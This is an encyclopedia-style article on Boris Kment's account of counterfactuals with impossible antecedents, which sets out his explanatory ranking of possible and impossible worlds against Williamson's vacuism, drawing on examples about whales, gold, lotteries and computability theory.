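# Boris Kment on counterfactuals with impossible antecedents

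## The dispute over counterfactuals with impossible antecedents

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case", where A is the antecedent and C the consequent. A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true in any circumstances. Since around 1970, most philosophers have worked with one broad theory of what makes counterfactuals true, which has the awkward result that every counterpossible is true, no matter what its consequent is. Vacuism is the view that this result is correct. Non-vacuists think that some counterpossibles are false.

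Boris Kment, a philosopher at Princeton, is a non-vacuist. In *Modality and Explanatory Reasoning* (2014), he keeps the outline of the standard theory but adds impossible worlds and ranks all worlds by rules based on what explains what.

### The standard account and how vacuism follows

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 explained counterfactuals in terms of worlds, which are complete ways for reality to be. The less a world departs from the actual one, the closer it is. Roughly, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds at the closest worlds where its antecedent holds. For example, "If I had pressed this button, there would have been an explosion" is true if some world where the speaker presses the button and an explosion follows is closer than any world where the speaker presses it and no explosion follows.

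Which worlds count as close depends on the conversation. Lewis's example is Julius Caesar in command in the Korean War. Caesar would have used the atom bomb if the speakers hold fixed the weapons available in Korea, but catapults if they hold fixed the kind of army he actually had.

Vacuism follows in four steps:

1. Stalnaker and Lewis admit only possible worlds.
2. An impossible antecedent holds at no possible world.
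3. So there is no world where the antecedent holds and the consequent fails.
4. Only a world of that sort could make the counterfactual false, so it is true.

On Lewis's careful wording, a counterfactual is true if there is no world where its antecedent is true, or if some world where both the antecedent and the consequent are true is closer than any where only the antecedent is. Brogaard and Salerno (2012), in *Remarks on counterpossibles*, point out that the first condition explicitly covers impossible antecedents. In *Counterpossibles*, a survey of the debate, Kocurek compares this case to the claim that all the zebras in an office are wearing pants, which is true if the office has no zebras.

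Only the laws of nature prevent things from travelling faster than light, and there are possible worlds with other laws, so the standard account handles "if something had travelled faster than light" like any other counterfactual. Trouble starts with metaphysical impossibility. Water could not have been hydrogen peroxide, because to be water is to be H2O, and no change in the laws of nature would alter that. Logical impossibility is stricter still. An example is the supposition that the Liar sentence ("this sentence is not true") is both true and not true. False mathematical claims, such as 5 + 7 = 13, also hold at no possible world.

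### Kment's examples and the counterpart reply

Kment asks how Hillary Clinton's views would differ if Antonin Scalia, the conservative Supreme Court justice, had been her father. Many philosophers think that a person could not have had different parents, which would make the supposition metaphysically impossible. The question still seems to have better and worse answers, but according to vacuism they are all equally true. A vacuist even has to accept that "if whales had not been mammals, they would have been mammals", because whales are mammals by nature.

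Lewis can defend the standard account against the Clinton case with his counterpart theory, on which nobody exists at more than one world. Clinton could have been a pilot because, at some other world, a person sufficiently like her, called her counterpart, is a pilot. How similar someone must be to count as her counterpart depends on the conversation. In most conversations no daughter of Scalia's qualifies, so it is true to say that Clinton could not have been his daughter. But asking what she would have thought if Scalia had been her father invites a looser standard, on which a daughter of his does qualify. The antecedent is then possible, and the question has a substantive answer.

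Kment grants that this accounts for both impressions, though he had argued in a 2012 paper that counterpart theory of this kind is mistaken. He adds that the explanation does not extend to the supposition that there are no numbers. Loosening the standard changes who counts as Clinton, but the supposition about numbers is not about how a particular individual might have been. If there are numbers at every possible world, no choice of counterparts will produce a world without them.

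### Williamson's argument from simplicity

Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, defended vacuism in his 2007 book *The Philosophy of Philosophy* and has returned to it several times since. His 2017 paper *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives an argument with two premises. The first is that if A could not hold without C, then C would hold if A did. The second is that if A could not hold at all, then it could not hold without C, whatever C is. It follows that if A is impossible, everything would hold if A did.

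Suppose that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds make its antecedent true and which of those also make its consequent true. No possible world makes an impossible antecedent true, so both sets are empty for every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent). Counterpossibles must then be either all true or all false. "If A were the case, A would be the case" is surely always true, even when A is impossible, so they must all be true.

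The dispute also matters to Williamson because he thinks people learn what is necessary through counterfactuals. Roughly, A is necessary when a contradiction would follow if A were false. The first premise of the short argument helps establish this link between necessity and counterfactuals.

Brogaard and Salerno reply that the first premise is only as plausible as vacuism itself, since anyone who thinks there are false counterpossibles already has counterexamples to it. In *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, Berto, French and colleagues (2017) address the worry that non-vacuists are left with too weak a logic. They give up closure, the rule that if certain things would be true given A, then whatever follows logically from them would also be true given A. In classical logic any contradiction implies any other, so closure entails that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both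 raining and not raining. They are happy to lose that result, and they can still keep closure for every possible antecedent, provided that all possible worlds are closer than any impossible one.

Williamson is suspicious of a conditional that obeys a strong and simple logic except on the rare occasions when its antecedent is impossible, and he asks how speakers could have acquired it. This is a fair point about theoretical economy, and probably the best argument for vacuism. It is a reason to want strong evidence from vacuism's opponents, but it cannot show by itself that their evidence is bad.

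One popular objection to vacuism fails. Brogaard and Salerno argue that if all counterpossibles were true, as vacuism holds, they would be uninformative. Williamson replies that truth and informativeness are different. On his view, it is true that 2 + 2 would be 5 if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof of the theorem by asserting this, because nobody was in a position to know it before the theorem was proved.

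### Swapping names

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for the planet Venus. In his 2007 book, Williamson gives the example of a rocket that would have hit Hesperus if it had continued on its course. It plainly follows that the rocket would have hit Phosphorus. He argues that counterfactuals concern the things themselves, so the speaker's choice of name should never affect whether a counterfactual is true. The choice does matter in reports of belief, but those are about how people represent the world.

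Non-vacuists cannot always allow a name to be replaced with another name for the same thing. "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" is trivially true. But replacing "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" in the consequent gives "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus", which looks false.

Berto and colleagues argue that substitution can also fail outside talk about representation. Their example is grounding, the non-causal explanation of less fundamental facts by more fundamental ones. Many philosophers think that replacing a claim about grounds with a necessarily equivalent one can make a true explanation false. Berto and colleagues say the rocket inference has an unstated premise, that the rocket could have continued on its course. Given that premise, the closest worlds are all possible ones, where Hesperus is Phosphorus,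 so one name can replace the other.

Williamson objects that this divides counterfactuals into two kinds, because replacing a name with another name for the same thing can change a counterfactual's truth value only when the antecedent is impossible. The objection seems overstated against Berto and colleagues, who apply a single rule to all counterfactuals. The difference arises because true identities hold at every possible world but fail at some impossible ones.

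### Proof by contradiction

The argument from mathematics is harder for non-vacuists to answer. To prove that there is no largest prime, suppose that p is the largest, and let p! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, since no prime up to p divides it. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would also be composite, since it is bigger than p. It would then be both prime and composite, which is absurd, so there is no largest prime. Williamson argues that all these counterpossibles should count as true, since good mathematics supports them. Non-vacuists tend to evaluate counterpossibles at worlds where the consequences of the antecedent do not all hold, so they need to explain what entitles a mathematician to draw those consequences.

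The dispute began over a simpler case, in which someone asked for 5 + 7 answers "11". It seems that this answer would still have been wrong if 5 + 7 were 13. Williamson replied in 2007 that the example fails when thought through. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1, so somebody who gave 0 right answers would have given 1. Brogaard and Salerno reject these steps because a world where 5 + 7 is 13 and the rest of arithmetic is unchanged conflicts with fewer background facts than one where 0 is 1, and so seems closer. Williamson answers that rejecting such steps would also undermine the proof about primes, and that mathematicians never compare the closeness of impossible worlds in the middle of a proof.

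Berto and colleagues give two answers. The "if ... would" in a proof may only mark an assumption, or it may be a real counterfactual whose context determines what is held fixed, as with Caesar in Korea. People doing a proof hold the facts about addition and multiplication fixed, which makes the conditionals about p! + 1 true, but people discussing whether there could be a greatest number don't hold them fixed. In the case of the sum, one can conclude that the answer would be wrong from just the facts that the person said "11" and that 11 is not 13, while Williamson's argument that it would be right also relies on a good deal of arithmetic.

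Williamson had anticipated the appeal to context. He argues that if context could stop us from holding arithmetic fixed, the conclusion that p! + 1 would be both prime and composite should have that effect, but the proof still sounds perfectly good. This objection has some force, although people in the middle of a proof have an obvious reason to hold arithmetic fixed, since they are trying to find out what it rules out. Williamson also says that context can change how worlds are ranked but not which worlds are in the ranking. That objection does not apply to Berto and colleagues, whose set of worlds never changes.

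### Why some counterpossibles seem false

Thomas Hobbes thought he had squared the circle, a geometrical construction that is in fact impossible. The standard counterexample to vacuism, from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, is the claim that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would have cared. This sounds false to nearly everyone. It sounds false to Williamson too, at first, and he has an explanation for why it does.

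Williamson thinks people judge a counterfactual by supposing the antecedent and then assessing the consequent within the supposition. Given "if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would have cared", they picture Hobbes busy in his room, see that the children would neither have known nor cared, and reject the conditional without considering that the construction is impossible. Judging this way also leads people to reject "if A, not C" once they have accepted "if A, C". This rule of thumb is reliable when A is possible, but when A is impossible, both conditionals are true on Williamson's view, so the rule misleads. He compares "every unicorn is hornless", which sounds false but is true in modern logic because there are no unicorns.

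Berto and colleagues give pairs of counterfactuals that do not fit the heuristic. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and so does the version ending "it would not be raining". "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" seems false, and so does the version ending "it would not be Tuesday". Williamson can deal with the rain pair, since he allows that reflection sometimes overrides a heuristic, though Kocurek remarks that this makes it hard to say what would count against the theory. The Tuesday pair is harder to deal with because supposing a contradiction provides no information about the day of the week. The procedure should therefore leave people undecided, but they seem to reject both counterfactuals.

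Kocurek also notes that many philosophers still judge some counterpossibles false when they know that the antecedent is impossible, though they have no similar trouble with claims about unicorns. In *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro*, Nolan (2022) questions whether people reach their judgements about conditionals by supposing things. Perhaps they instead use prior judgements about conditionals to work out what follows from a supposition.

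Williamson's own position may also have an internal problem. *Does Williamson’s Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* argues that his heuristic and his counterfactual account of necessity together trivialise our judgements about what is necessary and possible. The two might conflict because, to find A necessary, a thinker must accept that its falsity would lead to a contradiction, but a thinker who rejects contradictions under every supposition will reject that conditional too. To avoid this, the paper proposes a weaker assumption about how people assess pairs of inconsistent statements. Vacuism is compatible with this change, but Williamson's explanation of the Hobbes case relies on the heuristic giving wrong verdicts on counterpossibles, which it then need not do.

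### A case from computability theory

Because the two sides disagree about how far to trust ordinary verdicts, Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, turned to relative computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies whether solving one problem would make it possible to solve another. A problem is decidable if some algorithm would answer every instance of it correctly in a finite time. No algorithm can decide which sentences of predicate logic are valid (the validity problem), whether a given program will eventually stop (the halting problem), or which sentences of arithmetic are true. Logicians imagine a computer with an "oracle", a device that supplies correct answers about validity. The computer could use those answers to solve the halting problem, but not to work out which sentences of arithmetic are true. So logicians accept that if the validity problem were decidable,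 the halting problem would be too, but they deny that arithmetical truth would be.

Jenny argues that both conditionals are counterpossibles because algorithms are abstract objects that exist necessarily or not at all. If vacuism were correct, any undecidable problem would be reducible to any other, and the theory would have nothing to study.

A counterfactual with an impossible antecedent can go from true to false when something is added to its antecedent, whereas the conditionals in proofs by contradiction stay true whatever is added. For example, it is true that if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would still be undecidable. The conditional becomes false if its antecedent also says that arithmetical truth is decidable.

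A vacuist could say that the logicians are really talking about what we could work out if we had an oracle, which is strange but possible. Jenny replies that Hartley Rogers, in his textbook, starts from an informal notion of reducibility, finds one formal definition too narrow to capture it, and only then introduces oracle machines. *The counterpossibles of science* offers an alternative that vacuists can accept, on which people understand reducibility by reasoning from the antecedent to the consequent while ignoring the antecedent's impossibility, much as in Williamson's heuristic. The theorems are safe either way, since their official definitions contain no counterfactuals. Still, this is better evidence against vacuism than the Hobbes case, because the verdicts come from experts and agree with the theorems, so it is hard to dismiss them as a mistake.

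Non-vacuists, in turn, must say which impossible worlds are close. Brogaard and Salerno propose that the closer of two impossible worlds is the one with fewer sentences that formally conflict with the relevant background facts. If the two tie, the closer one is the world that preserves more of the implications a speaker could recognise a priori. Williamson doubts that counting will help when worlds contain infinitely many sentences. He also objects that this approach ranks possible worlds by what they are like, but impossible ones partly by what a speaker can work out. Baras (2020), in *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?*, proved that the rule has a counterintuitive result, and found that a suggested repair has a surprising implication. Kment instead ranks possible and impossible worlds by the same standard.

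## How Kment orders worlds by explanation

Kment first developed his standard for ordinary counterfactuals, as a criticism of Lewis's rules for deciding which worlds are close, and later applied it to impossible worlds.

### Lewis's rules and the coin toss

Lewis needed rules because everyday resemblance gives the wrong answers. If Richard Nixon had pressed the button that launches nuclear missiles, there would have been a catastrophe. But a devastated world is far less like ours than a world where Nixon presses the button, the signal fails in the wire and life goes on much as before. If closeness were ordinary resemblance, the world where the signal fails would be closer, and it would follow that pressing the button would have been harmless.

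Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, describes how Lewis avoids this result. Lewis starts by assuming determinism, on which the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Nixon could then have pressed the button only if the entire past had been different or something had broken the laws. Lewis ranks the considerations as follows:

1. It matters most to avoid large and widespread breaches of the laws.
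2. Next comes the size of the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly.
3. After that, it matters to avoid small, local breaches.
4. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

Under these rules, the closest worlds share the actual past until shortly before Nixon acts. Then a tiny miracle, such as a few extra neurons firing in his brain, makes him press the button. A second tiny miracle could stop the signal, but his fingerprint would still be on the button and light would still carry his image into space, so that world would match ours only approximately from then on. Removing every trace would take an enormous miracle, so the missiles launch in the closest worlds.

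Kment accepts the tiny miracle, but he thinks Lewis's rules leave out why a shared fact obtains. He restates his main examples in a second paper from the same year, *Counterfactuals and the Analysis of Necessity*. Fred tosses a fair coin whose outcome is pure chance. An onlooker turns down a bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. If the onlooker had taken the bet, the coin would still have landed heads. But if Susie had tossed the coin instead of Fred, it might have landed tails. Lewis's rules give no reason to count a match in the outcome when the bet changes but ignore it when the person tossing changes.

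The cases differ in that the bet has no influence on the coin, whereas Fred's toss is part of what led to heads. Kment generalises from this that a fact two worlds share makes them closer if and only if it has the same explanation in both. He uses "explanation" to mean the reason in the world why something is so, whether or not anyone knows it. Explanations in this sense include causes, laws and grounds.

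### Where impossible worlds come in

*Counterfactuals and Explanation* uses only possible worlds, so all counterpossibles are still true on its account. Kment introduces impossible worlds in the second paper, where he wants to define metaphysical necessity. He starts from the idea that a necessary truth would have been true no matter what else had been the case. A definition based on this idea would be circular if counterfactuals had to be explained in terms of possible worlds. He therefore explains them in terms of worlds in general, including impossible ones.

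He also had a reason independent of this project. He takes it to be impossible that Margaret Thatcher was his mother, but he denies that if she had been his mother, she would still not have been his mother. In that paper, a world is a set of propositions that settles every question, and a proposition is true at a world if it belongs to the set. An impossible world is one that includes an impossible proposition. Lewis could not have said this, because he thought other worlds were concrete things like our own universe.

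### The explanatory criterion of relevance

In the 2014 book, Kment turns the principle about shared explanations into the explanatory criterion of relevance. Suppose a fact f obtains both in the actual world and in another world w. This match affects how close w is to the actual world if and only if w also contains every fact that partly explains f in the actual world, whether that fact is a cause, a ground or a law. The criterion determines only which matches count, and Kment has further rules for how much they count.

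Metaphysical laws are general principles that play the same role in grounding that natural laws play in causation. For example, an atom is a gold atom because it has atomic number 79 and because having that atomic number is what it is to be a gold atom. This second fact is a metaphysical law. Kment also holds that laws explain the patterns that conform to them, whereas Humeans think the patterns determine what the laws are. The book assumes that the Humeans are wrong and does not try to prove it.

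Kment illustrates the criterion with a lottery example adapted from Dorothy Edgington. Someone turns down ticket number 17 just before the draw, and 17 wins. It seems true that if they had bought the ticket, they would have won. This assumes that 17 would still have come up. The explanation of that result includes the machine, how it was running and the laws that govern it. Buying the ticket changes none of this, so the closest worlds where the person buys it contain the whole explanation. Matching the actual result therefore counts toward closeness, and worlds where 17 wins are closer than worlds where it loses.

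Now suppose the organisers used machine A but could have used an identical machine B. It seems false that 17 would still have won if they had used B. The use of machine A is part of the actual explanation of the result, and it is missing from every world where they use B. A match in the result therefore no longer counts towards closeness. Worlds where 17 wins are no closer than worlds where another number wins, so we can say only that 17 might have won.

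The same test works for laws. If someone let go of a pencil in mid-air, it would fall. Bodies actually conform to the law of gravitation because it is a law, and it remains a law in the closest worlds where someone drops the pencil, so conforming to it makes those worlds closer. But it seems false that bodies would still conform to it if it were not a law. That supposition removes the reason they conform, so worlds where they happen to conform anyway are not made closer by it.

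Kment's gold example extends this to impossible suppositions. His *Replies to Sullivan and Lange*, a response to two critics of the book, argues that if having atomic number 79 were not what it is to be a gold atom, it would no longer be true that all and only atoms with that number are gold. The reason is the same as with gravitation. All gold atoms have atomic number 79 because of a metaphysical law, and the supposition removes that law. Using the same reasoning for possible and impossible suppositions is an advantage over Brogaard and Salerno's approach, which needs a special rule for impossible worlds.

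### Sullivan's objection

Meghan Sullivan, one of the two critics, argues that the data do not require the full criterion. She prefers a causal criterion, under which a shared particular fact counts if and only if the other world contains all its actual causes. Her criterion works for the lottery, where the relevant explanation is causal.

Kment replies with the case of a magician whose spell arranges some blocks on a floor at midnight. The blocks form a square. In one alternative arrangement they would form a square in different positions, and in another they would not form a square. It seems false that if the blocks had been in one of these other arrangements, they would still have formed a square. But all the causes of the square come before midnight, and the closest worlds with a different arrangement are just like ours until then. On the causal criterion, the match in shape therefore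 counts towards closeness, so the worlds with a square are closer. On the full criterion the match does not count, because the blocks' exact positions ground their shape, and those positions are different.

Sullivan suggests also requiring a shared fact to describe local matters, a condition the square might not meet. Kment is not sure whether this works, but says that even if it does, Sullivan needs two principles where Kment needs one.

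Sullivan also doubts that people have clear intuitions about the gravitation and gold cases. Kment answers that almost every philosopher he has asked was strongly inclined to call the gravitation counterfactual false, though he has asked fewer people about the gold one. The causal criterion covers only particular facts, so it cannot explain these cases, but Kment does not say that they refute it.

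The blocks example supports Kment's view better than the gravitation example does. Hardly anyone would deny that the positions of the blocks explain the shape they form, but his treatment of gravitation depends on the claim that laws explain patterns, which Humeans reject. Humeans can agree that the counterfactual is false without accepting his account of why.

Sullivan also worries that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. People explain why grasshoppers are green by citing evolution in one conversation and pigments in another. If the facts about explanation shifted in the same way, the criterion would have no stable basis. Kment replies that there is one complete explanation, going back to the Big Bang, and that people mention the parts their listeners care about. This is plausible for the grasshoppers, since the evolutionary explanation remains true in a lesson on pigments.

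### Weights and spheres

Among the matches that pass the test, those in metaphysical laws weigh most. Put simply, a world that has the actual metaphysical laws and obeys them is closer to ours than any world that does not, however well the other world matches ours otherwise. Matches in natural laws come next, and then matches in particular facts about history.

This produces nested spheres around the actual world, each containing all the worlds within some distance of it. Kment's *Précis of Modality and Explanatory Reasoning* (2015) uses the spheres to define necessity. A proposition is metaphysically necessary if it is true at every world in the sphere of worlds that have and obey the actual metaphysical laws. A smaller sphere contains the worlds that also have the actual natural laws. A proposition true at every world in that sphere is nomically necessary, which is the weaker kind of necessity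 associated with the laws of nature.

Necessity is therefore a matter of degree. A football team that lost could easily have won if all it needed was for the goalkeeper to stand two inches to the right, but not if it needed new players and years of extra training. Metaphysical necessities are truths that could have been false only at a very great distance from how things are.

Worlds in the nomic sphere must have the same natural laws as ours, but they need not obey them perfectly, because in Kment's view a principle can remain a law despite a few exceptions. They must, however, obey the metaphysical laws. For example, Kment did not have tea one morning. If determinism is true, the closest worlds where he had tea contain a small breach of the actual natural laws, as in the Nixon case. So at least one of those laws could easily have been false, although the set of laws could not easily have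 been different.

In the second 2006 paper, Kment gives a reason for ranking laws above particular facts. If we suppose that a fact does not obtain, matches in everything that depends on it also stop counting. Giving up a fact that helps to explain many others therefore usually loses more matches than giving up one that explains few. Truths about the natures of things help to explain what those things are like, and natural laws help to explain events, but events do not explain the laws. Kment also puts mathematics in the top rank, because mathematical truths help to explain some laws of nature.

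Kment offers this as a rule of thumb, and it has exceptions. If either of two causes would have been enough for an effect, removing one leaves the effect in place. Removing the effect then takes a bigger change than removing either cause, although both causes help to explain it. The argument makes it reasonable to give metaphysical laws a lot of weight, but it doesn't show that no amount of other similarity could outweigh them. To support that stronger claim, Kment relies on the purpose of counterfactual reasoning.

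If Kment is right about the weights, every possible world is closer than every impossible one. Berto and colleagues assumed this to keep the usual logic for counterfactuals with possible antecedents. The assumption is controversial even among non-vacuists. Baras notes that several writers, including Nolan, think an impossible world can sometimes be closer than a possible one. Kment can allow for this in special conversations, because his ranking describes only the standard that people use by default.

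### The whale example

Kment's account can now deal with the claim that if whales had not been mammals, they would have been mammals:

1. Part of what it is to be a whale is to be a mammal, which makes this a metaphysical law.
2. Every world in the metaphysical sphere has this law and obeys it, so none of them contains a whale that is not a mammal.
3. Outside the sphere there are worlds where whales are not mammals. These worlds break a metaphysical law, but they need not contain a contradiction.
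4. At a consistent world where whales are not mammals, it is false that they are mammals.
5. The consequent therefore fails at the closest worlds where the antecedent holds, and the counterfactual is false.

The explanatory criterion hardly matters here. The consequent is false at every consistent world where whales are not mammals, so the order of those worlds makes no difference. The example is a good reason to accept impossible worlds, but it is not evidence for Kment's way of ranking them.

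The ranking matters for other consequents. It is a fact that whales are either mammals or fungi, because they are mammals. If that fact counted towards closeness, worlds where whales are fungi would have an advantage, and it might be true that whales would have been fungi if they had not been mammals. The criterion excludes the either-or fact because its explanation, that whales are mammals, is missing from all the worlds in question. But nothing about the nature of whales explains why Paris is in France, so a match in that fact still counts.

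### The limit at logic

Unlike the supposition about whales, a contradictory supposition is not true in any consistent world. In the second 2006 paper, Kment was undecided about how to treat such cases. Most people he asked agreed that ordinary counterpossibles are not trivial, but they disagreed about suppositions that contradict themselves, such as that there are triangles without three angles. Some could not tell what they were supposed to imagine. He left open whether there are inconsistent worlds, but said that if there are, they are further away than all the consistent ones, because otherwise a consistent supposition could lead to a contradiction.

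The book requires every world to be logically consistent. The *Précis* counts a counterfactual as true if and only if some world where both the antecedent and the consequent hold is closer than any world where the antecedent holds and the consequent is false. This condition fails if the antecedent holds at no world, so, as Baras points out, the book makes every counterfactual with a logically impossible antecedent false.

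This makes such counterfactuals trivially false, whereas vacuism makes them trivially true. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" is false, as Berto and colleagues want, but so is "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining", which they think is true. Williamson would object too, since he considers it obvious that if A were the case, A would be the case.

One repair, which the second 2006 paper leaves open, would be to add inconsistent worlds that are further away than all the consistent ones. The result for the whale example would not change, because consistent worlds where whales are not mammals would be closer than inconsistent ones. But the problem with contradictory suppositions would return if everything that a world's propositions entail in classical logic were also true at that world, because a contradiction classically entails every proposition. Suppose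 that at some world it is both raining and not raining. Since it is raining, it is either raining or Tuesday. Since it is also not raining, it must be Tuesday. The same steps would prove any other claim, including that it is not Tuesday.

Every proposition is then true at every inconsistent world, so ranking these worlds cannot make some counterfactuals with contradictory antecedents true and others false. If a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds at the closest worlds where its antecedent does, all counterfactuals of this kind are true, as vacuists hold. The wording in the *Précis* would make them all false instead, since the consequent and its negation would both hold at each of these worlds.

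Kment could avoid this problem with a logic in which contradictions do not entail everything, but his work suggests one in which they do. The book gives no account of logical truth. The second 2006 paper uses free logic, which allows names that refer to nothing, so that "Elvis exists" is not a truth of logic, but this does not affect the steps from rain to Tuesday. The clearest evidence is in the *Replies to Sullivan and Lange*, where Kment says that, roughly, a proposition follows from others if and only if it is true at every world where they all hold. If all worlds are consistent, a contradiction holds at none of them, so every proposition trivially follows from it.

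The second 2006 paper's definition of truth at a world would avoid the problem. If only the members of a set are true at it, a set can contain both "it is raining" and "it is not raining" without containing "it is Tuesday". Kment would then have to say which of these inconsistent sets are closest.

The suppositions about Clinton, whales and the absence of numbers are all free of contradiction, so this limit does not affect them. It matters most in disputes about logic itself. Some philosophers believe that the Liar sentence is both true and not true, but deny that everything else is therefore true. Their critics may want to ask what would be the case if these philosophers were right, but on the book's account every answer to that question is false.

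## Why testing explanations calls for impossible scenarios

Kment thinks people rank unreal scenarios by standards built around explanation, rather than by other possible standards, because they use counterfactuals to find out what explains what. For example, suppose that Fred says something tactless to Susie on a Friday and the two of them fight that Sunday. Anyone who wonders whether the remark led to the fight would naturally ask whether they would have fought without it. Kment allows that counterfactuals have other uses, such as judging how close a nuclear plant came to an accident or choosing what to do. But someone making a decision mostly considers scenarios that differ from the actual world only in the decision and its consequences, while someone testing an explanation may have to consider scenarios with different laws, some of which are impossible.

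### Mill's method of difference

Kment starts with a procedure that uses only real cases. A laptop is plugged in, but its nearly empty battery isn't charging. The fault could be in the battery, the adapter or the outlet. When the owner plugs the same battery and adapter into a different outlet, the battery starts to charge, so the owner concludes that the first outlet was the problem. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference, and scientists use a more careful version of it in controlled experiments.

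In general, the observer compares two situations. In the first, factors A, B, C and D are present, and E follows. In the second, B, C and D are present without A, and E does not follow. If A to D include everything that was causally relevant to E in the first situation, A was one of E's causes. In the laptop example, A is the dead outlet, E is the battery's failure to charge, and B to D are the battery, the adapter and the other conditions.

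Kment explains why this works with what he calls the determination idea. If determinism is true, the causes of a fact and the laws involved in its explanation together determine that it obtains, roughly in the sense that the fact follows logically from them. The second situation contains B to D and has the same laws, but E is missing, so E does not follow from B to D and the laws. B to D therefore cannot include all the causes of E. Since A to D did include them all, A must be a cause.

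The determination idea gives only a necessary condition for a list of facts to include all the causes, not a definition of causation. Kment does not insist that the idea is true. He needs only the claim that people rely on it in everyday reasoning, at least as a working assumption. *Determinism and the Method of Difference* (2011) argues that the standard method can lead to conclusions that contradict the principles of deterministic causation, because it treats whatever makes a difference in one test setup as a cause. People might still reason this way, but the objection threatens Kment's further claim that the reasoning is reliable in a wide range of cases.

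### Imagining the second situation

Often there is no second situation to observe. Nobody can rerun Fred and Susie's weekend without the remark, for example. According to Kment, the second situation is needed only to show that B to D and the laws do not determine E. Someone who knows enough about the laws can show this by imagining B to D without A, letting events unfold by the actual laws, and seeing whether E happens. This is a simplified version of how people decide whether E would have happened without A.

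People testing an explanation can then use the ordering of worlds by closeness to decide which facts to keep. This also helps explain why laws should weigh so much in the ordering. If the laws changed along with Fred's remark, the absence of a fight would be no evidence of what the actual laws determine. So a person testing a particular fact should keep the actual laws wherever the supposition allows. This reasoning gives less support for ranking metaphysical laws above natural ones, since the test may need both.

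Observation cannot show whether a law helps to explain something because, as Kment (2015) points out in *Modality, Metaphysics, and Method*, the laws never vary between situations that actually obtain. Every outlet in a house, for example, is subject to the same laws of electricity. We therefore have to imagine that a principle is not a law while the other relevant factors stay as they are. Suppose a coffee cup is pushed off a table and smashes. If gravitation were not a law, the push and the planet underneath would no longer guarantee a fall, so the law is part of the explanation.

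### The argument from metaphysical laws

The same test seems to work for metaphysical laws, such as the one about gold. If a gold atom kept its atomic number, 79, but being gold consisted in something else, the atom's number and the remaining laws would no longer guarantee that it was gold. Kment accepts a version of the determination idea for grounding, on which grounds and metaphysical laws together determine what they explain. So the law is part of why the atom is gold.

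This provides an argument against vacuism:

1. People test whether one fact helps to explain another by asking whether the second would have obtained without the first.
2. This test works for metaphysical laws as well as for particular facts and natural laws.
3. It is metaphysically impossible for a metaphysical law not to be a law.
4. The test can work for metaphysical laws only if some counterfactuals that suppose them away are false.
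5. So some counterpossibles are false.

The fourth premise is hard to deny. If every counterpossible were true, it would be true that Paris would not be in France if having atomic number 79 were not what it is to be gold. The nature of gold would then pass the test for being one of the reasons why Paris is in France.

The third premise follows from Kment's definition of necessity, though *Replies to Sullivan and Lange* notes one exception. It may be part of Fred's nature that he came from a particular sperm and egg, but in a possible world where Fred never exists, nothing is part of his nature. This exception does not affect laws about gold. A philosopher who thinks that metaphysical laws in general could have been different would reject the premise and could run the whole test using only possible worlds.

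The second premise is the most open to objection. It relies on a close analogy between science and metaphysics, one of the main topics of Nina Emery and Christopher Hill's 2017 comments on the book. Physicists can often calculate what a different natural law would lead to, but it is less obvious what anyone is calculating when they consider a different nature for gold. They may simply be reporting the view of gold they started with. The test is also not the only way to learn about metaphysical laws. In *Essence and Modal Knowledge* (2021), Kment suggests that people can infer them as the best explanation of what they already know, or learn them by mastering the relevant concepts.

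### Can a vacuist keep the test?

A vacuist could accept the reasoning about gold but deny that its result depends on a counterfactual. On Kment's account, the imagined scenario only has to show that some facts and laws do not logically entail another fact, and the vacuist could check this directly. "This atom is gold" does not follow from "this atom has atomic number 79" without a further premise about gold, whether or not counterpossibles are trivial.

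The difficulty is choosing the premises. All atoms with atomic number 79 are gold. If the vacuist keeps that fact while removing the law behind it, it still follows that the atom is gold, and the law looks irrelevant. The vacuist must therefore leave out facts that obtain because of the law. Kment's explanatory criterion of relevance excludes such facts, but a vacuist can use it as a rule for choosing premises without accepting that it determines whether counterfactuals are true.

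Another option is to treat the altered law as a useful fiction, as an engineer might treat a surface as frictionless. This approach requires rules about what else is true in the fiction, and those rules would have to resemble Kment's ordering. It also requires an explanation of why a story about gold should be evidence about real gold. The obvious explanation is that the story shows what does and does not follow from the other facts, but that relies on entailment again. Treating the law as a fiction also avoids few metaphysical commitments, since Kment's impossible worlds are only collections of propositions.

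So a vacuist can keep the practice, but loses Kment's simple account of why people state the results as counterfactuals. He thinks counterfactuals are a convenient way to record a step in this kind of reasoning, and that they would be useless for metaphysical laws if all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents were true. Williamson instead explains why people talk this way by appealing to his suppositional heuristic. Kment's argument therefore gives a reason to prefer non-vacuism, but does not refute vacuism.

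### A world without numbers

Philosophers disagree about whether mathematical facts help to explain physical events. Kment observes that one can ask whether those events would unfold differently if there were no numbers, and that this question seems non-trivial.

If they would, that would be some evidence that numbers help to explain them, but Kment's official rule for drawing such conclusions may not cover the case. The rule applies when the fact supposed away is a particular fact about history, or a fact about what the metaphysical laws or the fundamental natural laws are. The existence of numbers is not part of history, and it falls under the rule only if it amounts to a fact about metaphysical laws, which is open to dispute.

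Even if events would be just the same without numbers, numbers might still explain something. Kment stresses that one fact can help to explain another even if the second would have been the case without the first. At most, we would lose one reason for thinking that numbers matter to physics.

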